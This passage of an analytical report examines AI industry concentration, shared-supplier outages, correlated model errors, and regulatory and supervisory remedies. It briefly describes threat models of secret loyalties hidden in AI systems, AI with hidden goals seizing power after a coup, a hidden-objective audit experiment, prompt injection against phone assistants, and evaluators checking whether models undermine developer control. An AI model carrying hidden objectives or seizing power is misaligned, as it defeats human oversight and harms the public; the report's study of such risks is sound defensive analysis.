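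The third danger is exclusive access, which could let a few people use superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking against everyone else. This danger exists even if the army doesn't use AI, and it makes the other two easier to bring about. For instance, an executive could use superior models to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

Davidson and colleagues discuss the number of leading projects more than the number of layers each project controls. How much each number matters varies between the steps of their argument.

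| Step | Does it need a large capability lead? | Does it need vertical integration? |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI** | No. Several equally good developers could supply the systems | No |
| **Executive hides a loyalty in the systems a government buys** | A lead helps, because auditors with weaker AI may miss it | No, but it helps if the same company also hosts and tests the systems |
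| **Few people have exclusive access to the best models** | Yes | No, but an integrated company has less need to sell access |
| **Nobody can cut off the group's computing power** | No | A company that owns its data centres has no cloud supplier that can refuse it |

A developer's lead in capability over its rivals matters most, and a developer far ahead would be dangerous even if it rented every chip. Buying from several companies doesn't always provide protection. Davidson and colleagues warn that several military contractors could use one developer's AI to build their systems, and a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all of those systems.

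They also mention a nonviolent path, without saying how likely it is. A company that kept a monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than everyone else until it owned most of the economy. If it began with 1 percent of a country's output and grew 30 percent a year while the rest grew 3 percent, it would produce half of the total after about 20 years. Integration probably matters more here, because the company would have to expand into many industries.

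The most basic objection is that such AI may be a long way off. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the experts' median date for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. They reply that many researchers and company leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years, and that this is soon enough to justify preparing.

The number of leading developers could also grow. Davidson and colleagues found that four groups developed the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. They still expect the number to fall because of rising costs, automated research and possible government centralisation. The large number of suppliers in 2026 is some evidence against this forecast, but it is not a test of what happens after AI automates its own development.

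Auditors might also find secret loyalties. In one experiment, teams with access to a model's training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. This is encouraging for audits with full access, but the researchers didn't have superhuman AI to help them hide the objective.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If the AI had hidden goals, it might take power for itself after the coup. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless plotter's attempt even more dangerous.

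### Governments and the companies they depend on

An integrated company is easier to supervise than a chain of separate ones, and a government can attach conditions to its contracts with the company. But a government that relies on one company for its data centres, models and software may hesitate to punish it, and the company can hire the experts the regulator needs.

Governments can coerce AI companies as well. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department soon after Anthropic's talks failed.

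This dispute complicates one of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend. They want developers' contracts to restrict how governments use AI, and point out that a government can't change those terms by itself. But it can threaten the developer or find another one. Competition among developers protects the government from a company that wants too much power, but also helps the government get around a company that refuses to help it abuse power.

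Even a market with many separate developers would depend on Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories, so those two companies could decide how fast any developer grew.

### Separation, equal access and public provision

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They say the basic chain of chips, cloud computing, models and applications is fairly stable, so AI does not change too fast to regulate. Most of the tools they propose come from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, such as railways and telephone companies.

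| Remedy | Effect in a case like Cursor's | Possible safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Separation:** a company may not own businesses in certain neighbouring layers | OpenAI would have to give up Codex, or SpaceX would have to sell Cursor | Nobody has the authority to repair the whole product |
| **Non-discrimination:** a supplier must serve similar customers on similar terms | OpenAI would need a good reason to refuse Cursor | A developer may have to supply a customer it distrusts |
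| **Interoperability:** products must work with competing suppliers' products | Cursor could change models more easily | More combinations need testing |
| **Public provision:** government offers computing capacity or models | Cursor would have another supplier | A public model could spread or centralise dangerous capabilities |

Separating model developers from application companies would remove a developer's incentive to harm rival applications, because it would no longer own a competing one. Separating cloud companies from developers as well would let regulators check one's records against the other's. But separation would bring back the housing assistant's problem of unwritten assumptions. It would also do little about a developer with a large capability lead, since that developer would still control the strongest model.

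A duty to serve everyone equally conflicts more directly with safety, because restricted release depends on refusing some customers. A rule could let developers refuse a customer on published safety grounds, provided they apply the same grounds to their own products. A developer could block the customer immediately and justify the decision to a regulator within, say, two weeks. The regulator would still have to judge claims like OpenAI's about SpaceX, where safety and commercial reasons support the same decision.

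Public provision covers very different projects. A public data centre for universities would let researchers test companies' claims without depending on those companies for computing power, a dependence that Marciniak criticises. It would be much less useful to a business serving millions of people. The House committees' report that discussed Cursor goes further and recommends a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with government computing resources and shared testing facilities. The government couldn't recall these models once they were released, even if they proved dangerous.

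A government could instead build a frontier model and keep it secret. That would avoid spreading the weights, but it could create the single leading project that Davidson and colleagues fear most, controlled by people who also command an army. The researchers advise against centralising AI development unless it's necessary to reduce other risks.

They prefer to share access to strong capabilities among several groups that can check one another. Where public release would be too dangerous, they suggest giving access to auditors, many of the company's own staff, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent developers. Each added group creates another opportunity for a spy or a careless employee to leak the model, so sharing access requires better security than keeping the model within one small team.

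## How shared suppliers make failures spread

Many separate companies protect customers from a failure only if the companies don't all depend on the same supplier. Suppose 20 companies sell appointment-booking assistants to clinics, and each assistant is down on 1 percent of days. If the breakdowns are unrelated, all 20 will practically never be down on the same day. But if every breakdown comes from a model that all 20 rent from one developer, they will all be down together on three or four days a year. The average clinic loses the same number of days either way, but in the second case it can't switch to another assistant during an outage.

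A standard formula shows how much protection extra companies give. Let *s*² be the variance of each company's loss, which measures how far the loss swings around its average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two companies' losses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always moving together). The variance of the average loss across *n* companies is

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 20 companies, the factor in brackets is 0.05 if *r* is 0. It rises to 0.525 if *r* is 0.5, as it would be if a shared supplier caused half the variance in each company's losses. Adding companies shrinks only the second term, so with 1,000 companies the factor would still be just over 0.5. Halving *r* to 0.25 with the original 20 companies would cut it to about 0.29. New application companies therefore add little protection if they rent the same model or cloud as everyone else.

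### Two outages

On the night of October 19, 2025, a database called DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that updates the database's network addresses. Three copies of this software ran independently so that updates would continue if one failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left the database with no addresses. Engineers had to fix this by hand.

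Engineers restored the database's addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted until the following afternoon because other AWS services relied on the database. The system that starts new servers had a backlog it couldn't clear. Later, automatic health checks failed on servers whose network connections weren't ready, which took working equipment out of service. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the disruption reached Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among others.

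Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But a defect made Redshift, another AWS database, check some users' accounts in Northern Virginia, where the failure occurred, so they couldn't log in even if they had chosen a data centre on another continent.

The causes of a larger AI outage are less clear. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the morning of September 3, 2026. Claude's errors began at about 6:23 Pacific time, and Grok went down at about 6:30 for three and a half hours. SpaceX blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX but hadn't said whether Claude's errors were connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

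OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error that began at about 7:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that no public information confirmed a common cause. Users sent more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT to the tracking site Downdetector, the most for ChatGPT in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor buys models from several developers, but it also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude failing together.

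ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some people suggested users who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has shown this, but failures can spread that way even between companies with no supplier in common. If three developers have equal traffic and one fails, each of the others gets 50 percent more requests, assuming the users divide evenly. With five developers, the increase is 25 percent. If two of three fail, the last gets three times its normal traffic.

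### Mistakes that models share

Models can also fail together while every server is working. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

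Later studies measured the correlation between models' errors directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks and found much more independence between two of its models. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a number of independent models, using *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the inverse of the factor in the variance formula.

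| Source | Models | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 out of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Small models | 0.59 | 1.7 out of 30 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 out of 2 |

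Buying from different developers often helps less than one might expect. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Hard questions that every model gets wrong seem to explain little of the correlation between frontier models. When the researchers used the results of weaker models to adjust for difficulty, the correlation barely changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on another.

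Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

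Shared mistakes weaken the common precaution of asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another.

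Ownership probably matters less here than how developers train their models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers use overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. Even a fully integrated company that makes its own chips may therefore share mistakes with its rivals.

Choosing less similar models can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones, but adding the small models to a panel didn't guarantee better judgments. On one dataset, three frontier models voting together were right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of 11.

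### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can make decisions worse even in normal times, when no disaster occurs and one might expect the shared algorithm to improve them.

In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that its competitor can also use. The employers then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

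Suppose two employers are choosing among three candidates, worth $100,000, $20,000 and nothing to either employer. Each employer's recruiters mistakenly rank the best candidate last 20 percent of the time, and otherwise rank everyone correctly. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 8 percent of the time. If the employers use their own recruiters, and the two teams make mistakes independently, both employers miss the best candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they both use the algorithm, both miss her 8 percent of the time. The table shows what each employer can expect to gain.

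| | Second employer uses recruiters | Second employer uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **First employer uses recruiters** | $58,000 each | $54,400 for the first, $64,000 for the second |
| **First employer uses algorithm** | $64,000 for the first, $54,400 for the second | $56,000 each |

An employer gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. So both employers use it, and each ends up $2,000 worse off than if neither had.

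Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the employer that hires second must do better when the employer that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

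The problem disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, both employers would be better off with an algorithm that missed the best candidate less than 4 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the losses could be in other models of monoculture.

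Simulations with real CVs also give mixed results. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each of the 20 used a different model, around 20 percent got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

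In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, sharing a single model made employers less likely to hire the best applicants. But the applicants who got jobs were happier with them, because the same people received many offers and could choose. Accuracy can also be worth some loss of diversity. Employers did best with the latest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

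### When suppliers own shares in their customers

Failures can spread through financial ties as well as through software. Several cloud companies own shares in the developers that buy their computing capacity. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion of similar gains, though neither company had sold the shares.

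Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of a developer worth $200 billion and sells it $10 billion of computing capacity a year. If the developer's value and spending both halve, the cloud company loses $15 billion on its shares and $5 billion a year in sales. A supplier without shares would lose only the sales. If the cloud company then builds fewer data centres, chipmakers lose orders, and other developers may struggle to get computing capacity. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic got into financial trouble, two of the largest cloud companies would lose money at once.

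Sharma warns that these holdings could turn one company's failure into a wider crisis, and wants antitrust authorities to unwind them. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is. A fall in share prices doesn't by itself shut down a data centre, and large cloud companies have other profitable businesses. A rich shareholder might also rescue a developer that would otherwise have had to close, so the holdings could contain small failures even if they spread large ones.

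### Spare capacity, second suppliers and portability

Spare capacity protects against broken equipment and sudden surges in traffic, but much less against a fault in software that every copy runs. AWS had three copies of its updating program, and the outage began when two of them interfered with each other.

A second supplier helps more if its failures are unrelated to the first's. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for less than an hour a year. If the correlation is 0.5, they will be down together for about 44 hours. To estimate that correlation, a customer needs to know what each supplier depends on. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't properly assess the risk when suppliers fail together and don't establish why. A regulator deciding which suppliers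 to designate as critical would need much the same information.

Each new supplier also adds risk and work. If a clinic gives patient records to two companies, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking them, the yearly chance of a leak is about 2 percent. Adding one alternative for each of the housing assistant's five parts would create 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Testing them one after another, at two to three days each, would take 64 to 96 days.

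The clinic could avoid some of this by paying for one supplier and keeping its data and software *portable*, meaning easy to move to another. This costs less than using two suppliers all the time, but switching takes longer. Hopkins and colleagues note that switching is especially slow for applications built around one model's quirks. The clinic also needs to practise the move. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then blocked legitimate users.

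The AWS outage also revived a debate about leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't depend on a cloud company's servers, but it has to maintain and secure its own.

### When integration contains a failure

How many products fail together depends more on the number of suppliers in each layer than on who owns them. Suppose four clouds and four models serve 20 assistants, with each cloud and each model serving five. The loss of any one cloud or model takes down five assistants, whether four integrated companies each supply one cloud and one model or separate companies supply them. If all 20 assistants use the same cloud, its failure takes down all of them, whether or not the cloud company also makes models.

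Integration can keep a failure from spreading when a company runs its own stack and shares little of it with others. On September 3, Google's Gemini was less widely disrupted than ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, according to IBTimes Australia. Google's control of its own chips and data centres may have helped, but one morning's disruption is weak evidence of that.

Integration makes a failure spread further when a company's products depend on one another, or when the company also supplies its rivals. A hospital that buys its records system, email and diagnostic model from one company could lose all three at once. Because AWS's services depend on one another, an addressing fault disrupted many of them for a long time. SpaceX's outage in Memphis affected other companies as well as its own Grok.

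An integrated company can still limit the damage by building barriers between its own systems. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty updating software worldwide until it could fix the fault. Load balancers spread traffic across servers, and AWS also planned to limit how much equipment a single one can remove when health checks fail.

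## Special supervision for dominant or systemically important AI firms

When many products depend on one supplier, a government can supervise that supplier more closely than the rest of its industry. Several legal regimes already do this. Some apply to companies with market power, and others to firms or models with *systemic importance*, meaning that their failure would cause wide harm beyond the firm's own customers. A company can have one without the other. A dominant search engine may be safe, while a small developer that loses control of a dangerous model could harm millions of people who don't use its products.

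### What brings a company under each regime

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which addresses market power, lets the European Commission name a platform company a *gatekeeper* if businesses depend on it to reach users. Each designation covers a particular service, so a company can be a gatekeeper for its search engine but not for its cloud. The UK's version is *strategic market status*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives a company this status for a specific digital activity, and each designation lasts five years.

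The AI Act addresses dangerous models. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Financial regulators are concerned with the stability of banks and markets. In the EU and the UK, they can supervise technology companies that banks can't do without. American regulators apply stricter rules to systemically important financial institutions.

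Some American states have also passed laws for large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is aimed at the same developers.

| Regime | Who falls under it | Main requirements | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU gatekeepers** | Presumed at €7.5 billion of EU turnover or a €75 billion market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Work with rivals' products, let customers take their data elsewhere, don't favour own services | Unfair competition |
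| **UK strategic market status** | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, plus entrenched market power and strategic significance | Rules that the CMA writes for each company | Unfair competition |
| **EU systemic-risk models** | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Large-scale harm from a model |
| **EU critical technology suppliers to finance** | Many financial firms depend on the supplier and can't easily replace it | Accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Disruption of finance |
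| **UK critical third parties** | Treasury decides that a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | Test resilience and report incidents | Disruption of finance |
| **US systemically important institutions** | Banks with $250 billion in assets, and other financial companies chosen by a council of regulators | More capital, stress tests, plans for an orderly failure | Financial crises |
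| **California and New York frontier laws** | Models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Catastrophic harm from a model |

Many of the numerical thresholds only create a presumption that companies can rebut. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing met the DMA's thresholds, but in 2024 the Commission accepted the companies' arguments that neither was an important gateway. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made a similar argument in court and lost.

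### Google and DeepSeek

Google is the most integrated of the main AI companies, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. The table shows how each fares, using Epoch's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Regime | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **EU gatekeepers** | Yes, for search, Android and several other services, but not its cloud | No |
| **UK strategic market status** | Yes, for search and mobile platforms | No |
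| **EU systemic-risk models** | Almost certainly, for its largest Gemini models | V3.2 is below the threshold by a factor of 2.4 |
| **Critical suppliers to finance** | Yes in the EU, for its cloud | No |
| **US systemically important institutions** | No, because it isn't a financial company | No, for the same reason |
| **State frontier laws** | Almost certainly | V3.2 is below the threshold by a factor of 24, and revenue is probably too low as well |

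Google falls under five of these regimes. The European Commission applies two, and the CMA, EU financial supervisors and state authorities apply the rest. The financial supervisors who inspect Google's cloud are concerned with banks, not with the safety of Google's models, so they might not notice a change to the cloud that weakened a safeguard on Gemini.

DeepSeek falls under none of them at V3.2's size. The Commission could still classify one of its models as posing systemic risk, because the AI Act lets it consider capabilities and user numbers as well as compute. The financial regimes would have trouble supervising DeepSeek even if half of Europe's banks ran its models. A bank that downloads the weights and runs them itself has no continuing supplier for a regulator to inspect.

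Compute and revenue are both poor guides to what a model can do. GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests of exploits, and developers can copy some abilities cheaply through distillation. Under the state laws, a start-up could also use investors' money to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, long before it earned much from customers, and owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million in a year.

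OpenAI shows a different gap in the DMA. Its market value is far above the €75 billion threshold, and it reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. But the DMA applies only to listed types of service, so the Commission would have to classify a chatbot as one of them, such as a search engine or a "virtual assistant". The presumption also requires a company to have met the user thresholds in each of three financial years.

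### The European position in late 2026

The Commission published its first statutory review of the DMA in the first half of 2026, according to Mondaq. The review doesn't change the law by itself, and the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any stand-alone AI assistant as of early December. Similarly, when the UK's CMA gave Google strategic market status for search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

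In the meantime, the Commission has used ordinary competition law. Mondaq reports that the Commission imposed temporary measures on Meta in its first case about AI and abuse of a dominant position. The case concerns Meta's decision to exclude rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Competition cases let the Commission act without first designating a firm, but it has to prove an abuse each time.

Cloud services are closer to designation. In November 2025 the Commission began to investigate Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be designated as gatekeepers. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that neither meets the numerical thresholds. The Commission therefore had to rely on its power to designate a company after an investigation.

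The European Commission's preliminary finding that AWS and Azure should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act had a lot to do with AI. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* reports that the Commission found that customers have difficulty leaving the two clouds, that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in which cloud a business buys, and that much of the new demand for AI stays inside the two companies' own systems. This is an argument about integration, because a cloud company that also offers popular models can use them to win and keep cloud customers.

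On November 30, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission would designate both cloud units as gatekeepers within weeks, though it had not made a final decision. The sources also expected new conditions beyond the DMA's existing duties but wouldn't describe them. AWS says that competition in Europe is healthy. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. Early in the year, AWS had 28 percent of the world market, Azure 21 percent, and Google Cloud 14 percent.

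The two companies would have six months to comply after designation, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. The Commission has so far fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the DMA. It can therefore enforce the DMA against gatekeepers, but none of the DMA's duties would require AWS to test whether a model on its servers is dangerous.

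### When opening a system makes it less secure

The DMA requires gatekeepers for operating systems to let other companies' products use the same features that their own products use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this applies to AI on Android, where Gemini can use functions that rival assistants can't. Google replied that more rules could harm privacy and security.

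Google has a commercial reason to argue this, but the danger is real. An assistant that can read and send messages on a phone is an easy target for prompt injection, and attackers gain another target with each company whose assistant gets this access.

Suppose each assistant has a 0.2 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. If there is one assistant, a break-in exposes every user. If there are 50 with equal shares of users, the chance of at least one break-in rises to about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰), but each break-in exposes only 2 percent of users. The average number of people exposed each year is the same in both cases. Openness therefore harms security overall if the newcomers are less careful than the gatekeeper or if the shared access itself creates a new weakness, but not merely because there are more assistants.

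That is a reason for minimum security standards for everyone who gets access. The DMA already allows for them. A gatekeeper can take measures to protect the integrity of its operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. The Commission can also suspend a duty on grounds of public health or public security. In the UK, a company can defend conduct that breaks a CMA rule by showing that the conduct benefits users more than it harms competition.

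Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A gatekeeper that decides for itself what is safe can keep rivals out for years with vague warnings, but one that needs a regulator's permission to block a dangerous app may act too late to prevent harm. In 2024, Apple instead postponed its new AI features in the EU for months and blamed the DMA's interoperability duties, leaving European users without either the features or the competition in the meantime.

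These conflicts are milder for cloud services. Portability lets a hospital move its data after an outage and requires little access to the cloud company's internal systems. A thief could copy the data during the transfer, but encryption and identity checks can remove most of that risk. The DMA's current duties also stop well short of requiring a developer to publish its weights or to give every customer the hacking abilities it offers only to vetted security teams.

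### What bank supervision has achieved

Bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest American banks throughout the year. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and can order changes, so this arrangement is an obvious model for supervising AI developers.

There is decent evidence that examination reduces risk. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when an office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving, so examinations in the region became less frequent for a reason unrelated to the institutions. Those institutions then grew faster, made riskier investments and had more costly failures than comparable ones elsewhere.

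Closer supervision seems to help even when banks are already supervised. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the examiners' time, and a bank that is among the largest in one district might rank much lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this to compare similar banks that got different amounts of attention. Those that got more had less risky loans and steadier results, without lower profits or growth. The finding on profits and growth is some evidence against the fear that supervision would cripple AI developers, although an AI race rewards speed more than ordinary banking does.

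Examiners who work inside a company may still look in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that year that about 110 federal examiners worked at the bank, but none were based in that office.

Examiners can also see a problem and do too little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff hadn't acted forcefully enough. A developer's staff can make the same mistake, as OpenAI's did when they let a test continue after an alarm in June. An outside team would also watch for problems, but someone would still need the authority and willingness to stop the test.

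### Plans for failure and the expectation of rescue

Large American banks must write *resolution plans* for closing without public money or a wider crisis. An equivalent plan for an AI developer would specify who keeps the models a hospital uses running, who guards the weights, and who preserves the logs if the company collapses. A bankruptcy judge had to deal with some of these questions after Character.AI had already failed.

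The banking plans have had mixed results. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks as not credible, so for several years those banks had plans that might not have worked. When Credit Suisse nearly failed in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS with public support instead of using the prepared plan. Still, *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) estimated that requiring the plans raised banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, apparently because investors became less sure of a rescue.

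That expectation works as a subsidy, because lenders charge a company less interest if they think the government will save it. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that this advantage was worth up to $70 billion a year to large banks in the United States and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area. An AI developer that borrowed $100 billion at half a percentage point less than its rivals would save $500 million a year, which it could spend on growing faster than they do.

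Formal designation might strengthen the expectation of a government rescue by showing lenders which companies the government considers too important to lose. It might also weaken that expectation if designated companies have to hold more capital and prepare for failure. The evidence from banks doesn't settle which effect is larger.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres, then said that OpenAI wasn't seeking such a guarantee. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. His argument depends on the number of rivals, so it would be much less convincing for Nvidia or TSMC, regardless of what either company owned in other layers of the industry.

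### Companies that escaped designation

After the 2008 crisis, American regulators labelled four companies that weren't banks as systemically important. By 2018 none of them had the label.

General Electric got its finance business released from special supervision in 2016 by selling most of it. Regulators may have wanted this, since a smaller company is less dangerous to the financial system. An AI company could do the same by selling its cloud business. But it could also avoid supervision by moving its dangerous work to a company below the threshold, or by releasing slightly smaller models.

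MetLife, an insurance company, went to court to challenge its designation as systemically important. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the regulators hadn't assessed how likely the company was to fall into financial distress and had refused to consider the cost of supervision. If a court held an AI regulator to the same standard, the regulator would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Compute thresholds are crude, but they are easier to defend because a judge can check whether a developer has crossed them.

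The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the danger of setting a size threshold too high. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest banking rules apply automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion at the end of 2022. When it failed in March 2023, the government protected all its depositors to stop the panic from spreading, so a bank below the threshold was systemically important.

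### Evaluators inside AI developers

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months, and the danger also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures.

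In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which cites unnamed sources, reports that in the negotiations that followed, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions, and OpenAI says that it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

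Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

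UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. The biosafety non-profit SecureBio and others in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said in October that it could remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. But the terms in the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about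 risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence was removed, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, will help find faults during training.

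These assessment teams get less access than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the teams can use the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

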